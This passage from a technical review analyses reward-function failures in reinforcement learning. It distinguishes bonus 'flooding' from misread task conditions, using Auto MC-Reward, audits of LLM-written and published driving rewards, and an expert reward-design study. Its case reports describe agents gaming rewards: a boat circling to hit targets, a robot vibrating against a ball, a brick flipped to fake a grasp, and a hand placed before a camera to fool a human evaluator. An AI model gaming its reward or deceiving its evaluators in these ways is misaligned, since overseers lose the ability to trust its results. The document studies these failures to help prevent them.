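| Misread condition that fires once | 0.25 for the first toggle action, even with no door nearby | About 0.25 | Neither |
| Sound reward, training unfinished | 0.5 each for the key and the door, before the agent has found the goal | About 1 | Flooding |

A wrong diagnosis can lead to a useless repair. If the "door_opened" condition never fires, someone who believes the bonus is too weak will naturally increase it, but the agent will still receive nothing. If the condition fires constantly, reducing the bonus appears to work because the shaped return falls and the agent stops collecting the bonus, but the agent still gets no help with opening the door.

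Neither rule flags the bonus for the first toggle, because a return of 0.25 is too low for one and too high for the other. In the last example, the first rule would flag the reward function even though it is sound and the agent has learned two of the three stages. Weakening the milestones at that point could undo what the agent has learned.

### Auto MC-Reward

The distinction between code that fails to run properly and code that rewards the wrong thing predates Wang and colleagues' study. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for Minecraft, a game in which players explore, mine and build. It separated syntax errors, such as misunderstanding the format of an input, from semantic errors, such as ignoring facts about the game or misunderstanding the task. Its syntax errors include some mistakes that Wang and colleagues would call API misunderstandings.

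One instance of GPT-4, the Reward Designer, writes its reasoning as comments and then writes the code. A second, the Reward Critic, receives the code and information about the game and the inputs. It checks whether the code matches the comments, follows the required format and takes the game information into account. If the code fails a check, the Critic explains why and the Designer revises it, for up to three rounds. If the code later crashes in the game, the Designer also receives the error message.

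Li and colleagues illustrate a semantic error with a penalty for "magma", which the game calls "lava". The code runs without errors, but no block is called "magma", so the agent never receives the penalty. From the training results alone, the penalty would appear to be too weak. A reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the code with the block names in the prompt.

The Critic is less suited to finding task misreadings. Its prompt includes the task description but says it need not check the reward function against it. The Critic mainly compares the code with the Designer's comments, and these can agree even when the Designer has misunderstood the task. That leaves the Trajectory Analyzer, a third instance of GPT-4, which reads the last 32 steps of failed attempts and suggests what went wrong.

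Li and colleagues measured the effect of these components on a task in which the agent searches underground for diamonds:

| Components | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Designer only | 35.1% |
| Designer and Critic | 40.5% |
| Designer and Analyzer | 43.1% |
| All three | 45.2% |

The Critic adds 5.4 percentage points without the Analyzer and 2.1 with it, so the two may partly correct the same mistakes. The comparison does not show how many errors the Critic found or how many were semantic.

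Auto MC-Reward also restricts how rewards are weighted. The Designer writes one function for reaching the goal or dying and another for intermediate progress. The program keeps only the sign of each function's result, then multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0.1. In one published function, the agent's death subtracts 100 points, which the program turns into −1. Li and colleagues wanted the model to reason about situations instead of adjusting numbers.

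But fixing the weights does not prevent flooding, because it does not limit how often an agent can collect a reward term. With Li and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, an agent that collects 0.1 at every step indefinitely earns about 10, while reaching the goal is worth about 1. They found an agent moving back and forth to collect a reward for movement. The Designer responded by rewarding visits to new locations, which changed what the term detected and limited how often the agent could collect it.

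Even with this restriction, the model still sets the relative weights of the terms before the program takes the sign. In the same published function, getting closer to a diamond adds 1 to the progress score and seeing lava subtracts 1, so an agent that does both gets nothing. Pointing the camera outside a permitted range subtracts 2, which outweighs the gain from approaching the diamond.

The camera rule was a response to another fault. After the Designer added a penalty for having lava in view, the agent learned to look up or down so that the lava disappeared, and it stopped exploring properly. Looking away is the quicker way to avoid the penalty, whatever its size, because the agent can turn 15 degrees in one step but walk only 0.2 metres, and it can see blocks up to 64 metres away. By the rescaling test, this suggests that the fault is not one of magnitude, although Li and colleagues attribute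 it to excessive punishment. The comment in the code describes an agent "close to lava", but the condition is true whenever lava is visible. The Critic was supposed to catch this kind of mismatch between comment and code.

### The case for a domain split

Rewards for continuous control and for event-based tasks are likely to have different faults. A reward for continuous control is usually a sum of measured quantities, and the agent receives it at every step. The designer has to balance these quantities, and small differences accumulate over an episode.

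In Hopper, whether hopping pays more than standing still depends on the balance between the rewards for moving forward and for staying healthy. Hopping at a metre per second earns twice as much per step as standing still. Without discounting, a robot that hops and then falls has to last more than 500 of the 1,000 steps to beat standing still. At γ = 0.99, it has to last only 69. A larger reward for staying healthy would raise both numbers, and an unskilled agent might then learn only to stand still. Both terms measure what they are meant to, so the difficulty lies entirely in their weights.

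Rewarding a measured quantity can also work partly even when the designer picks a slightly wrong one. Hopper's foot and torso can move at different speeds, but over many steps the robot can hardly move one forward without the other, so an agent rewarded for the wrong speed would still learn something about hopping.

Event rewards depend on symbols, and similar symbols can have different meanings, so a reward condition based on them tends to be either right or completely wrong. In DoorKey, action 5 opens a door and action 4 drops an object, so a condition that is off by one is useless. Haiku's function detects the door opening by searching a text description of each event for the words "opened door". If the environment instead described the event as "the door is now open", the search would find nothing.

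The same reasoning applies to training language models. The reward is typically zero until the model has finished its response, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Rule-based rewards may then check the format with a regular expression, a pattern that text must match, or run tests on code the model has written. A pattern written for the wrong kind of bracket would reject every correct answer.

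### The case against it

The argument for the split describes typical rewards, but designers can also add a per-step bonus to an event-based task, and the two flooding examples from DoorKey show that language models do so. Event-based tasks may even be more vulnerable, because success usually ends the episode and so stops the bonuses. Yang and colleagues note that developers commonly set the discount factor to 1 when training language models. Under the break-even condition, any positive bonus per token, the unit of text a model produces in one step, would then favour longer responses.

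Continuous tasks also have many details that a reward writer can misread. In Hopper, for example, `obs[0]` is height, not horizontal position, and angles are in radians. A writer who wants to reward a lean of less than 10 degrees and writes `abs(angle) < 10` therefore allows a lean of up to 573 degrees. The condition is always true, so the intended reward for balance becomes a constant reward for keeping the episode going, which is as complete a mistake as using the wrong action number.

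A more basic problem is that flooding is hard to define in tasks such as Hopper, which have no completion reward to compare with the shaping reward. Wang and colleagues describe flooding as per-step rewards dominating the total and masking the signal from completion. In Hopper, per-step rewards make up the entire total by design, so on a literal reading every reasonable reward for the task meets the first condition but cannot meet the second.

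Wang and colleagues' automatic rule ran into this problem. Hopper has no success event, so the software recorded every episode as unsuccessful, while returns on the locomotion tasks were around 2,000. High return with zero success triggered the warning every time, whatever the reward function contained, and they eventually turned the rule off for these tasks. A person auditing the code could judge better, but would still have to decide when a per-step reward stops representing the task and becomes flooding. If auditors label rewards as flooding more readily in continuous control, the domain split could come partly from how flooding is defined.

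Instructions to the language model are another possible explanation. For continuous control, Wang and colleagues adapted the prompt to emphasise progress bonuses based on distance. For grid worlds, they later used a fuller prompt with instructions to prefer one-time milestones. Models given these different instructions would write different rewards even if the tasks had no effect.

### What evidence could decide the question

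To support the split, an audit would have to find flooding more often in continuous control and errors of meaning more often in event-based tasks. It would have to compare reward functions from the same writers, working under the same instructions, across many tasks of both kinds. Before reading the code, the auditors would need to fix definitions that work in both domains. For Hopper, they could call a term flooded if reducing its weight would make the agent move forward better.

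Such a result would not show whether the domain matters or only the form of the reward. To find out, researchers could swap the forms, giving a robot arm a single reward for reaching its target and a DoorKey agent a reward at every step for being near the key. If flooding disappears from the arm and appears in DoorKey, it depends on rewarding every step, and the split between domains only reflects which rewards people usually write for which tasks. If the arm's reward functions still flood more often, the domain itself matters.

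Frequent flooding in event-based tasks whose instructions allow per-step bonuses would count against the split, as would frequent misreadings in continuous control. Misreadings in continuous control may be hard to find, however. A wrong event in DoorKey usually leaves the success rate near zero, which prompts someone to inspect the code. But a Hopper agent rewarded for height can earn a high return, and because there is no success rate to check, the mistake may go unnoticed. Auditors who read only the reward functions that performed badly would therefore find more misreadings in event-based tasks even if both domains had equally many. A fair comparison must also include the reward functions that scored well.

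## Case reports: agents that collected bonuses and rewards that meant something else

Long before language models wrote reward code, researchers described agents that scored well without completing the task. The best-documented cases include both the reward rule and the behaviour, so readers can apply the rescaling test by considering whether changing the weights, or giving a bonus only once, would have fixed the reward.

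### Rewarding progress without penalising retreat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to a passage quoted by Klassen, their first reward function rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, approaching the distant goal for half of each lap and retreating for the other half. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, a lap with a 20-metre radius earned the reward for 40 metres of progress, even though it ended where it began.

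This is flooding, because the agent could collect the progress reward without limit. By the rescaling test, the fault is one of magnitude, since with discounting and a small enough bonus, riding to the goal would beat circling. But the obvious repair leaves the weight alone and changes what the term measures, from approach to net progress. It subtracts as much for driving away from the goal as the agent earns for driving towards it, which makes the reward potential-based.

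Later accounts of the bicycle differ from the original. Forbes and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward for moving near the goal by riding in small circles. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a bonus for balancing and an agent that circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. The difference affects the diagnosis, because a designer does want the bicycle to balance, so the only fault in a balancing bonus that is too large is its size. The slides accordingly suggest adjusting the scale of each reward, though they call this tricky in practice.

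Twenty-five years later, the same one-sided payment turned up in a much larger system. Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, trained an agent to find the place where a given photograph was taken inside a scanned building. The agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop, and it has up to 1,000 steps. Yadav and colleagues began with a reward function from earlier work by other researchers. With their settings, it consisted of:

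- 5 points for stopping within 1 metre of the goal;
- 5 points for stopping while facing the goal to within 25 degrees;
- the reduction in distance to the goal since the last step, in metres;
- the reduction in the angle to the goal since the last step, in radians, but only within 1 metre of the goal;
- a deduction of 0.01 per step.

The agent learned never to end the episode. It entered the one-metre circle, turned to look at the goal, left the circle, turned away from the goal and repeated this. It earned reward for turning towards the goal inside the circle but was not penalised for turning away outside it.

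A half-turn towards the goal earns π (about 3.14) points, so four half-turns earn more than the 10 points for finishing properly if rewards aren't discounted. The time penalty is far too small to prevent this, since even a 20-step round trip would lose only 0.2 points.

Yadav and colleagues repaired the reward by defining the angle as π whenever the agent is outside the circle, whichever way it faces. An agent that enters at an angle θ then gains π − θ at once, but it loses any reward it earned inside the circle when it leaves, so a round trip adds up to zero. They report that agents able to exploit the old reward could not exploit the new one.

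In principle, reweighting could also have stopped the loop. Two half-turns and two moves take 14 steps and lose the agent 0.14 points, so the turning reward would have had to shrink to less than a twentieth of its size. The agent would then earn at most 0.14 points for turning to face the goal, which gives it little guidance. Adding the missing penalty was the better repair, although the fault, as with the bicycle, can look like one of magnitude.

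The problem barely showed in the standard performance figures. For one network design, the success rate was 60.6% with the exploitable reward and 59.9% with the repaired one. A score that combines success with the directness of the agent's path rose from 27.9 to 33.5 with the repaired reward. Yadav and colleagues tested each agent every 25 million steps and reported the version with the highest success rate, so the published figure may have come from a version saved before the agent learned to loop.

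They suspect that earlier researchers missed the flaw because it shows only when training is large enough. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues more generally that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong reward, where a weaker one would have learned something closer to the intended behaviour. If so, a reward function that worked in one project can fail unchanged in the next.

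### Events that can happen again

The bicycle and the navigating agent earned reward for changes in a measured quantity. Reward flooding can also happen when agents are rewarded for events. Forbes and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper with the story of a football robot that was rewarded for touching the ball. The robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly, presumably because each vibration counted as a new touch. According to the Brown University slides, failures of this kind happen because many small rewards for touching the ball add up to more than the reward for scoring.

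The vibrating looks like a fault of magnitude if the designer only wanted the robot to reach the ball, because rewarding only the first touch would have stopped it and still drawn the robot there. A designer who wanted the robot to control the ball would need a different reward, because a robot can touch a ball without controlling it, and a bonus for the first touch gives no guidance about what to do next. Ng and colleagues traced well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack the potential form. A potential that is higher when the robot has the ball would have fixed the vibrating, since the robot would lose on each separation what it gained on each contact.

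The most famous case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people understand the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect success in the race.

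The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course in the normal way. On a benchmark that recorded only the score, the agent would have appeared to race better than humans.

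This case could be either flooding or a task misreading. Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling, which is flooding. That description fits best if finishing the race has its own reward, which the points for targets outweigh. According to OpenAI, however, the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The points for targets then stood in for the task reward instead of adding to it, and the people who chose the score had misjudged what it measured, which is a task misreading.

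The rescaling test does not settle whether this case is flooding or misreading, because if targets are the only source of reward, multiplying their value by any positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Rewarding each target only once per race would help a great deal, because the boat would have to leave the lagoon and follow the course to find new targets. But the reward would still not depend on whether the boat finished or beat the others, and getting it to race would take a new term in the reward. The case is therefore partly flooding and partly misreading.

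OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. The article doesn't report testing any of these on the boat.

### Paying for the highest risk instead of the sum

In a later robotics study, the researchers did test their repair, and its form helps explain the cause of the failure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) used PPO to look for safety flaws in a mobile factory robot. The agent controlled a simulated worker and was meant to walk in ways that led the robot to hit the worker. At each step the software calculated a risk score. A collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds of the worker and robot. If the robot was moving but not touching the worker, the score was e^(−d), where d is the distance between them, so it was always below 1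 and fell as they moved apart. If the robot was stationary and there was no collision, the score was zero.

Under the first reward function, the agent received the risk score at every step. It learned to walk in front of the robot and set off the laser scanner that triggers an emergency stop, then step out of the scanner's range so the robot started again. It repeated this until the attempt reached its 30-second limit. This sometimes stalled the simulations completely.

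The robot's controller is there to prevent collisions, so an agent that rarely causes one gets little reward from collisions compared with the steady reward from near misses. An immediate collision would still always be better, because at a discount factor of 0.99 an endless stream of rewards below 1 adds up to less than 100.

Huck and colleagues first added a rule that ended the attempt if the worker stayed in the scanner's range for a long time without a collision, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. They then kept the same risk score but gave the agent no reward until the last step, when it received the highest risk score of the whole attempt. A second near miss therefore added nothing unless it was closer than the first. They found no reward hacking in any run with this version. It also found more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 test configurations, compared with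 19 for the version that summed the scores.

Both rewards used the same formula for risk, so a faulty measure of risk cannot explain why the summed reward failed and the maximum worked. The fault was in the summing, which the rescaling test shows to be a fault of magnitude. Some doubt remains, because the new reward also arrived later, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the delay from the effect of taking the maximum. Designers seldom want the sum of a bonus for its own sake, so if this case counted as a misreading because a safety tester never wanted total risk, almost every case of flooding would count as one too.

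Huck and colleagues also cite computing time as evidence. Average running times fell by 19% to 61% in all nine combinations of starting position and scanner setting. But they fell by 19% to 29% even where the robot had no laser scanner and the stop-and-restart trick was impossible, so ending that trick can't account for all of the saving. The study covers a single robot, and Huck and colleagues do not claim that the findings hold generally.

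### The block that the robot turned over

The clearest misreading among the well-known cases involves a robot arm. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The agent earned 1 point for every step on which the bricks were stacked. To help it learn to stack them, they added smaller rewards for reaching the first brick (0.125) and grasping it (0.25). The brick counted as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they assumed was possible only if the arm was holding it.

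In one version, the code measured this height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the underside. The agent flipped the brick over, which put the underside on top, and collected the grasping reward without lifting the brick.

Their article describes the reward as based on the height of the brick's underside, and a reader asked why the agent had not put the upturned brick on top of the other one, which would have raised the underside further. Krakovna corrected the description in reply, explaining that the agent received a fixed reward once the underside was above 3 centimetres. Flipping the brick already earned the full reward, so the agent had nothing to gain from the harder task of stacking it.

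Changing the bonus's weight can't fix this reward. A larger grasping bonus makes flipping more attractive, and a smaller one gives the agent less help overall. If the agent can collect the bonus only once, it flips the brick once and still learns nothing about lifting. The code has to measure a different point or add a condition, such as requiring the top of the brick to be above its underside. The code was meant to detect a lifted brick but detected something else, so the mistake is an interface error, like a wrong action number.

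Even under the faulty reward, stacking earned more than flipping. An episode lasted 150 steps, so the grasping reward could add up to at most 37.5 points, while reliable stacking policies earned more than 100. The faulty reward harmed learning because the grasping bonus, which was meant to guide the agent towards stacking, led it to a position from which stacking was no easier.

The size of the rewards also caused a problem with the same arm. In another version, Popov and colleagues found that the agent held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. If the gap lasted five steps, the agent would lose 1.25 points by crossing it and then earn an extra 0.75 per step for stacking. A skilled agent would make up the loss within two steps, but an agent that usually dropped the brick never would. The code detected the right event,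 and rewarding the grasp only once would have removed the reason to keep holding the brick.

A human evaluator can make the same kind of mistake as the code that measured the brick. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that learned a grasping task from human feedback. It placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluator approved. The feedback rewarded the appearance of a grasp from one camera view, and changing the weight of that approval would not have made it a better sign of a real grasp.

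### Why the cases cannot be counted

One well-described case is enough to prove that a mechanism occurs in practice, and these cases do so for both flooding and misreading. The flooding cases involve rewards for measured quantities, such as distance and risk, as well as for events, such as hitting a target. The cases don't show how often either failure happens, because people publish failures that are surprising or funny and have little reason to write up the thousands of reward functions that worked. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020 by merging existing lists and inviting contributions. Such a list can't give a failure rate, and it over-represents failures that look good on video and under-represents less striking ones, such as weak shaping.

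The cases rule out a strict domain split. The robot arm is a continuous-control task, and its reward was misread. The boat's reward came from discrete events, and the boat went round in circles to collect it. However, the arm's misread reward depended on a yes-or-no condition, the 3-centimetre threshold, which is more typical of event-based tasks. That fits the suggestion that the form of the reward matters more than the domain, but a single case is weak support.

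## Audits of reward functions written by people and by language models

An audit can measure how often reward functions fail if it examines every one in a defined set. Researchers have audited reward functions from a language model, from published research on self-driving cars, and from experts who wrote them during an hour-long experiment.

### Forty-nine reward functions from a language model

In the first version of their study, from May 2026, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 reward functions that a language model had refined after seeing the results of a probe run, a short training run used to judge the reward function. They labelled 23 (47%) as flooding and 17 (35%) as semantic or interface misunderstanding. The other nine had mixed faults or fitted neither class, and only one was a clear case of weak shaping.

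They compared these labels with a second model's, which matched for 35 of the 49 functions. When the second model applied either of the two main labels, it agreed with the original label 94% of the time. It found all 17 cases of misunderstanding but only 65% of the flooding cases.

Most of the disagreements can be worked out from these figures. Wang and colleagues labelled 23 functions as flooding. The second model labelled 16, including 15 of those 23, so it missed eight. It labelled 18 functions as misunderstanding, and only one of those labels differed from theirs. It therefore put at most one of the eight missed flooding cases in the misunderstanding class and at least seven in the smaller categories. The two sets of labels agreed on only three of the nine functions outside the two main classes.

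The labellers therefore had little trouble telling flooding from misunderstanding, but often disagreed about whether a function was flooded. A wrong action number is an error whatever the bonus, but calling a function flooded requires judging the size of the rewards, and many functions combine a questionable per-step bonus with sound milestones. For example, Wang and colleagues say that the bonus of 0.01 for holding the key in Haiku's first DoorKey function causes flooding, yet with their discount factor an agent at the door still earns more by finishing the task.

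The disagreement changes which failure is more common. The second model labels 18 cases as misunderstanding and 16 as flooding. It could be wrong about the eight cases, but the reference labels are the paper's own, so the comparison measures agreement with those labels, not accuracy. A stronger check would be to remove the suspected bonus, retrain the agent and see whether it then does the task.

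### Testing the domain split

The first version also claimed that flooding dominated in continuous control and misunderstanding in event-based tasks, but it gave no table of counts by domain, and the totals alone are weak evidence for the claim. If, for example, 15 of the 49 functions came from continuous control and ten of those were flooded, the event-based tasks would have 13 cases of flooding and at most 17 of misunderstanding. Misunderstanding would then lead by at most four cases, which is fewer than the number of flooding cases on which the labellers disagreed.

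Selection for the sample also differed between domains. In a task with a success event, a function went to refinement only if the agent succeeded in less than 95% of attempts during the probe run, so the best DoorKey functions were excluded. Hopper and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, have no success event, so every function went to refinement, however good it was. The continuous-control part of the sample could therefore include ordinary dense rewards, which are easily mistaken for flooding. A labeller who could see the software's false warnings of reward hacking would have had a further reason to choose flooding.

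The prompts alone could have caused part of the split. The grid-world prompt asked for one-time bonuses and warned against continuous ones, while the continuous-control prompt asked for distance-based progress bonuses, which an agent can earn on many steps.

The prompts also affected how easily the model could misread a task. In the reaching tasks, where a robot arm has to touch a target, the code could read plainly named fields such as `distance_to_target`. In the grid worlds, the code received an action number and an array of coded numbers, and the basic prompt only summarised the interface. Interface errors disappeared from the checked functions once the prompt explained every number, so their frequency in event-based tasks partly reflects poor documentation.

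The domains are also less uniform than the claim implies. The two reaching tasks count as continuous control, like Hopper, but they also have a goal, like DoorKey, and succeed when the arm's tip comes within 0.05 of the target. The two examples of flooding in DoorKey cannot refute a claim about frequencies, but they show that warning against continuous bonuses does not reliably prevent flooding in an event-based task.

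The revised version of the study omits the labelled audit and the claim about domains. It calls the audit qualitative and "descriptive evidence only", but still reports that flooding and misunderstanding recur and that weak shaping is rarer. It keeps the phrase "domain split" but now uses it to describe how much the results depend on which reward function the language model happens to write.

The revised version's automatic check for interface errors covered 60 paired runs, in which three language models wrote functions for DoorKey and KeyCorridor, another grid-world puzzle. All the initial and final functions passed, but along the way the software rejected 29 attempts by one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro:

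- 14 contained no function that the software could extract;
- 11 tried to import forbidden modules;
- 3 returned a result in the wrong form;
- 1 used an undefined name.

None of these errors is flooding or a misreading of the task, and passing the check rules out only the crudest interface errors. For example, the check would presumably miss the line that rewards action 1 as if it meant "move right", because 1 is a valid action number.

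### Published rewards for self-driving cars

People make similar mistakes when they write rewards by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For ten of these they reconstructed the full reward function, usually by writing to the authors. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five indicates a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

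| Check | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for ways of driving instead of results, with no guarantee that this is safe? | 13 of 19 clearly included shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 did |
| Can the agent learn a loophole? | One case, not catastrophic |
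| Does it omit something that matters? | All 10 did |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Does the publication leave out part of the problem description? | 9 of 10 |

The second check compares a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never moves. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple example. A car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 point for crashing, so it ends with 3 points, while a parked car has 0. The published reward functions often had a much wider gap. Knox and colleagues calculated the following returns without discounting, and the last column follows from their figures:

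| Reward function | Crash halfway | Never moves | Arrives | Collision penalty | Penalty needed to rank the crash last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout driving (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | 10 | More than 661.5 |
| CARLA driving simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | 0.00002 | More than 501 |
| CIRL, a system trained in CARLA (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | 100 | More than 17,000 |

By the rescaling test, these are errors of magnitude, because each function has a separate term for collisions and a larger weight on it would put the outcomes in the right order. CIRL gives the car a reward equal to its speed in kilometres per hour at every step, ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car makes up for the penalty for hitting another vehicle in less than a fifth of a second. In the CARLA function, the penalty for a collision that causes total damage is smaller than the reward for driving a tenth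 of a millimetre, which makes it far too weak to affect learning. The car still has some incentive to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the episode and the car gets no reward for further progress.

None of the three is a clear case of flooding, because arriving earns about twice as much as crashing halfway. An agent that can drive safely does best by doing so. The fault matters for an agent that can't, because it earns more by setting out than by staying put, even when a crash is certain.

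The other four functions that preferred the crash are harder to classify:

- Two apply the same penalty to a crash and to a car that fails to move, so raising it lowers both scores equally. They need separate conditions, which makes this an error of meaning.
- One has no collision term, but it was written for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues warn against judging it by real-world safety standards.
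- One is for a car whose allowed speeds run from 40 to 80 km/h, so the comparison with a parked car is artificial.

The two functions that passed the check are also the only two of the nine without shaping. One gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting through an intersection. The other has only penalties. All seven that failed include at least one positive term that the car can collect while driving. The form of the reward can explain this pattern. All nine functions are for driving, which rules out a difference between domains as the explanation. However, nine functions are a small sample, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as shaping is subjective.

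### How much risk a reward accepts

The functions that passed the second check failed the third, which measures how often a car could crash before the reward function favoured staying parked. In an example from Knox's slides, arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that arrives nine times out of ten and crashes once has an expected return of 4 per trip, so the reward function favours driving with a 10% chance of a crash over staying parked.

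For the intersection task, Knox and colleagues calculate that a successful crossing scores 0.8, staying parked until time runs out scores −1 and a crash scores −10.1. Compared with staying parked, a success gains 1.8 and a crash loses 9.1, so driving scores better if the car succeeds more than about five times per crash. At about 20 metres per crossing, that threshold is one collision every 110 metres. Under the strictest of the nine functions, the threshold is about one collision per kilometre. By their rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel about 2,000 times as far as that between collisions.

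The collision penalty in the intersection reward is also wrong in magnitude. It would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 for the reward to require driving as safe as a drunk teenager's. But a penalty that large could prevent learning, because an unskilled agent would get the most reward by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or gradually raising the penalty to its proper value during training.

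Clipping and discounting, both common practices, can undo the correction. Knox warns in the slides about clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of a million for a collision shrinks to 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving. Discounting shrinks the penalties for distant events. CIRL used a discount factor of 0.9, so a collision three seconds ahead counts for 4% of its penalty.

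### Errors of meaning in the driving rewards

The shaping terms in the driving rewards include penalties for changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead and having the turn signal on. They detect the behaviour their writers named, but that behaviour is only sometimes bad. For example, the lane-change penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A smaller penalty does less harm, but it still applies to sensible lane changes as well as careless ones.

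One such term, in the racing-game reward, visibly affected how the cars drove. The reward was the car's speed along the track, reduced as the car moved away from the centre. Its designers noted that their cars didn't take the best line, partly because they always steered towards the middle. The designers also tested a version with a margin, which reduced the reward only beyond a set distance from the centre. The margin changed what the reward measured, whereas a smaller weight would only have weakened the pull towards the centre.

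Knox and colleagues compared the ten reconstructed functions with a list that included fuel, wear on the vehicle, obeying the law and the passengers' experience, and judged that every function left something out. Missing terms count as errors of meaning under the rescaling test, but they are poor evidence of misunderstanding, because a researcher testing an algorithm in a simulator may leave out passenger comfort deliberately.

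The audit found both kinds of error to be common in these rewards. Driving is mostly continuous control, so errors of magnitude should dominate if the domain split holds. The audit can't show whether they do, because its checks were not designed to separate the two kinds of error and a single function can fail several checks.

The sample is also biased in the opposite direction from the 49 functions written by a language model. Those functions entered the audit largely because they had done badly, while published rewards have survived testing. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published rewards, and they suggest that designers had already removed them by trial and error. Comparing the two failure rates would therefore be a poor way to judge whether people or language models write better rewards.

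### Experts designing rewards by trial and error

The driving researchers could only describe how they had arrived at their rewards. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports on experts who were observed while designing reward functions. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

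The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then has to return to the water to drink. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function for this task is just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

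| Reward function | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best function in an earlier study | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The 30 participants were mostly doctoral students with experience of reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. Each was paid $40, plus $10 for a result in the top ten. The first 12 participants worked on a six-by-six grid, which was difficult, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

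A reward function counted as valid if the best policy under it also achieved the highest possible true score. When food and water were close together, 25 of the 30 submitted functions were valid. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 were. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward function that did not describe the task in every layout.

Participant 25's reward function is an example of how this happens. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 per step. In the hardest four-by-four layout, the food is nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty. If it does, it can eat for about nine steps at 1 point each before it gets thirsty and has to spend nine steps going back at −1 each. Even a successful round trip therefore averages only about 0.1 per step, so the best policy is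 to stay and drink.

This is flooding in an event-based grid world. But participants could make few other kinds of mistake, because the four conditions were correct from the start and participants chose only the amounts. Apart from numbers with the wrong sign, every invalid function had an error of magnitude. The study shows that experts readily flood an event-based task, but not whether they do so more often than they misread one.

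Booth and colleagues also recorded what participants said as they worked. Most (83%) chose reward values by ranking how good each state was, usually giving the highest value to being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest to being both. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. In terms of the product wN, they chose the weight w without considering the count N, which Booth and colleagues identify as the main cause of the invalid functions. Knowing about accumulation did not always prevent the mistake. Participant 23 explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to stay at the water, yet submitted a function that assigned 0.5 to that state.

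Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone. The invalid reward functions in this experiment were therefore not needed to make the task learnable.

### Reward functions that suit only one algorithm

A valid reward function can still work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it does well in the setting where its designer tested it but does worse than an alternative across a wider range of settings. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit.

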